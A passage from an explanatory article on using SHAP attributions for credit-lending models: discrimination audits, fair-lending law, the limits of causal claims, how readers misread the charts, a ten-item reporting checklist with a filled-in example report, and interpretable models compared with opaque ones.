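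A model can also treat two applicants differently but give them the same decision. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two applicants who differ only in their group and both get loans, although the model penalises one more heavily for debt. An auditor can test for this by raising both applicants' debt ratios by ten points. If the log-odds of default rise by 0.8 for one and 1.2 for the other, some applicants in the second group will be refused at debt levels the lender accepts in the first.

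An audit for discrimination should rely mainly on approval rates by group, comparisons of matched applicants, and tests that change protected fields and their likely proxies. SHAP can help the auditor decide which fields to examine first.

US law on such evidence is changing. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms one group disproportionately. The CFPB removed it from Regulation B effective 21 July 2026, though Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether the courts will agree. Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some states also recognise them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). Many lenders therefore still have a legal reason to compare approval rates across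 groups.

Auditors can't make that comparison without knowing who belongs to which group. The EU's 2026 amendment lets more companies, including those that only use a high-risk system, process sensitive data to detect bias. The processing must be strictly necessary and subject to safeguards.

### Drawing scientific conclusions

A chart used to suggest hypotheses can often be wrong without doing much harm, as long as someone tests them. No chart can support a conclusion about the world by itself, even if it describes the model perfectly, because the model may rely on a feature that is only correlated with the real cause.

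Ragodos and colleagues sort the unsupported claims in business research into three types: that a feature raises or lowers the outcome, that it matters more than another feature, or that certain features matter most. Of the 63 papers that made such claims, 22 appeared in what they class as top journals, so good journals don't reliably filter these claims out. In their tests, combining SHAP and LIME for a single model didn't help. Averaging the explanations of several accurate models brought the scores closer to the true effects, but no remedy removed the mismatch.

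In published papers, Sarpong and Commey also found the mistaken claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. In the credit model, late payments have a score of 0.75, but one more late payment adds 0.5 to the prediction. To claim that debt causes default, a researcher needs an experiment or a study design that accounts for other causes, preferably using data other than those that led to the idea.

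### How people read the charts

Data scientists misread these displays, so there is little reason to expect a loan applicant to read them better. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using explanation tools, including SHAP, and surveyed 197. The participants tended to over-trust and misuse the tools, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

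Sheh suggests imagining that someone shows you a SHAP chart, tells you it came from a simple statistical model and asks what you think of it. They then correct themselves and say it came from a quite different kind of system. If your opinion changes, your confidence came from what you believed about the model rather than from the chart.

Sarpong and Commey note that studies in which experts use explanations in their actual work remain rare. Such studies are expensive and often too small to detect an effect. A lender can still run a cheap test by asking a few intended readers to predict the result of an edit. If several expect clearing both late payments to lower the log-odds by 0.75, the SHAP score, when the actual drop is 1.0, the chart needs a clearer label.

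### A checklist for reporting

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that anyone publishing attributions should report. They offer the list for discussion, not as an agreed standard.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| R1 | the model, its training data and the exact output explained |
| R2 | what counts as one feature, and any grouping, rescaling or smoothing before display |
| R3 | the reference case or background data |
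| R4 | the value function, or how the method perturbs inputs |
| R5 | how the method selects coalitions, or the path it follows from the reference to the case |
| R6 | which axioms the method satisfies |
| R7 | the number of samples, the random seeds and the remaining uncertainty |
| R8 | the result of a sanity check, such as randomising the model's weights |
| R9 | at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
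| R10 | known failures that could occur in this setting |

The list is practical, since their worked example, a credit model with 14 features, fits into a paragraph. But two entries in the example are doubtful. Under R7, they report no sampling error because TreeSHAP is exact, but it is exact only for the 1,000 background rows they used, and another sample would give slightly different scores. Under R10, they write that marginal SHAP gives too little credit to the joint effect of income and debt-to-income ratio (correlation 0.71). Correlation alone doesn't cause this, because marginal SHAP scores in an additive model don't depend on it.

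The list has no separate entry for the share of unrealistic rows, the results of realistic edits or the conclusions readers should avoid. The stability measures it suggests mostly concern small changes to the input, so they wouldn't show what happens after retraining.

### A filled-in report for the credit example

The table below adds those missing entries for the refused applicant. It uses the same model, scores and edits as earlier, but the figures for unrealistic rows and stability are made up.

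| Entry | Report |
|---|---|
| Question | Which fields did this model rely on when it refused this applicant? |
| Output scale | log-odds of default, 0.6 (probability 0.65); the lender refuses above 0.30 |
| SHAP variant | marginal, calculated over all 8 coalitions of the 3 features |
| Background data | 500 random rows from last year's applicants, including refused ones |
| Scores | debt ratio 1.60, late payments 0.75, postcode 0 |
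| Unrealistic rows | 6% of hybrid rows are farther from the nearest real applicant than 99% of real applicants are; predictions on them stay in the normal range |
| Stability, same model | over 10 new background samples, the scores typically vary by 0.05 and 0.02, and their order never changes |
| Stability, retrained | 23 of 25 new models refuse the applicant, and 21 of those 23 rank debt ratio first |
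| Other comparison group | against applicants who only just passed, late payments rank first |
| Edits | debt ratio to 30: probability 0.27, approved; late payments to 0: probability 0.40, still refused; ten other postcodes: no change |
| Reasons for the letter | debt payments relative to income; number of late payments |
| Conclusions not supported | that paying off debt would make this person less likely to default; that the lender's decisions don't differ by postcode; that debt ratio is the best predictor of default; that other applicants were refused for the same reasons |

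Late payments belong in the letter even though removing them wouldn't reverse the refusal. The CFPB's two methods select reasons by how far the applicant falls below the comparison group on each factor. An applicant could easily assume that changing a listed factor would get them the loan, so a helpful lender would also include the results of the edits.

The retraining entry doesn't affect the letter, but it would matter if the lender wanted to state publicly that debt ratio is the main factor in its lending. If the model's predictions on hybrid rows had been absurd, the lender would have needed to rely on realistic edits instead of the scores.

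### Using a model that people can read

Much of this work is unnecessary if the model is simple enough to read. A reader can see from the credit model's formula that ten more points of debt ratio add 0.8 to the log-odds and that postcode adds nothing. Sheh suggests that some users may not need an opaque model, and Ragodos and colleagues acknowledge that some readable models now predict about as well as opaque ones. A lender can test this for its own applicants by training both kinds and comparing their accuracy on new applications. If the opaque model is only slightly more accurate, the gain may not justify the extra checks and the risk of sending applicants wrong reasons.

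Correlated features make coefficients harder to interpret too. Suppose a linear regression uses two features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. With $n$ rows and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of each coefficient is about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n(1-\rho^2)}}.$$

For 1,000 rows and $\sigma = 1$, the standard error of each coefficient is 0.03 if the features are independent and 0.22 if their correlation is 0.99. At that correlation, if both true coefficients are 0.5, one sample could easily give 0.7 and 0.3, and the next could give the reverse. The sum of the two coefficients has a standard error of only 0.03, so the data determine the joint effect well but not how to divide it between the features. Coefficients can even have misleading signs, as in the loan model where a larger monthly repayment seemed to lower the risk.

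This is a strong objection to treating coefficients as facts about borrowers, but a much weaker one to using them to explain why this model refused Alice. If the fitted weights are 0.7 and 0.3, those weights produced her score, even if another sample might have given very different ones. An opaque model trained on the same data can be just as unstable, and the lender also has to establish that the explanation matches the model.

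Even a simple formula is hard to read if it has 400 terms, and short formulas rarely work for photographs or free text. People can also misread simple models, and one of the tools Kaur and colleagues studied plots the curves of an additive model. For loan data, the lender can avoid some of the trouble before training by dropping one of two nearly identical fields or combining them. This usually reduces accuracy only slightly, because the remaining field carries almost the same information.
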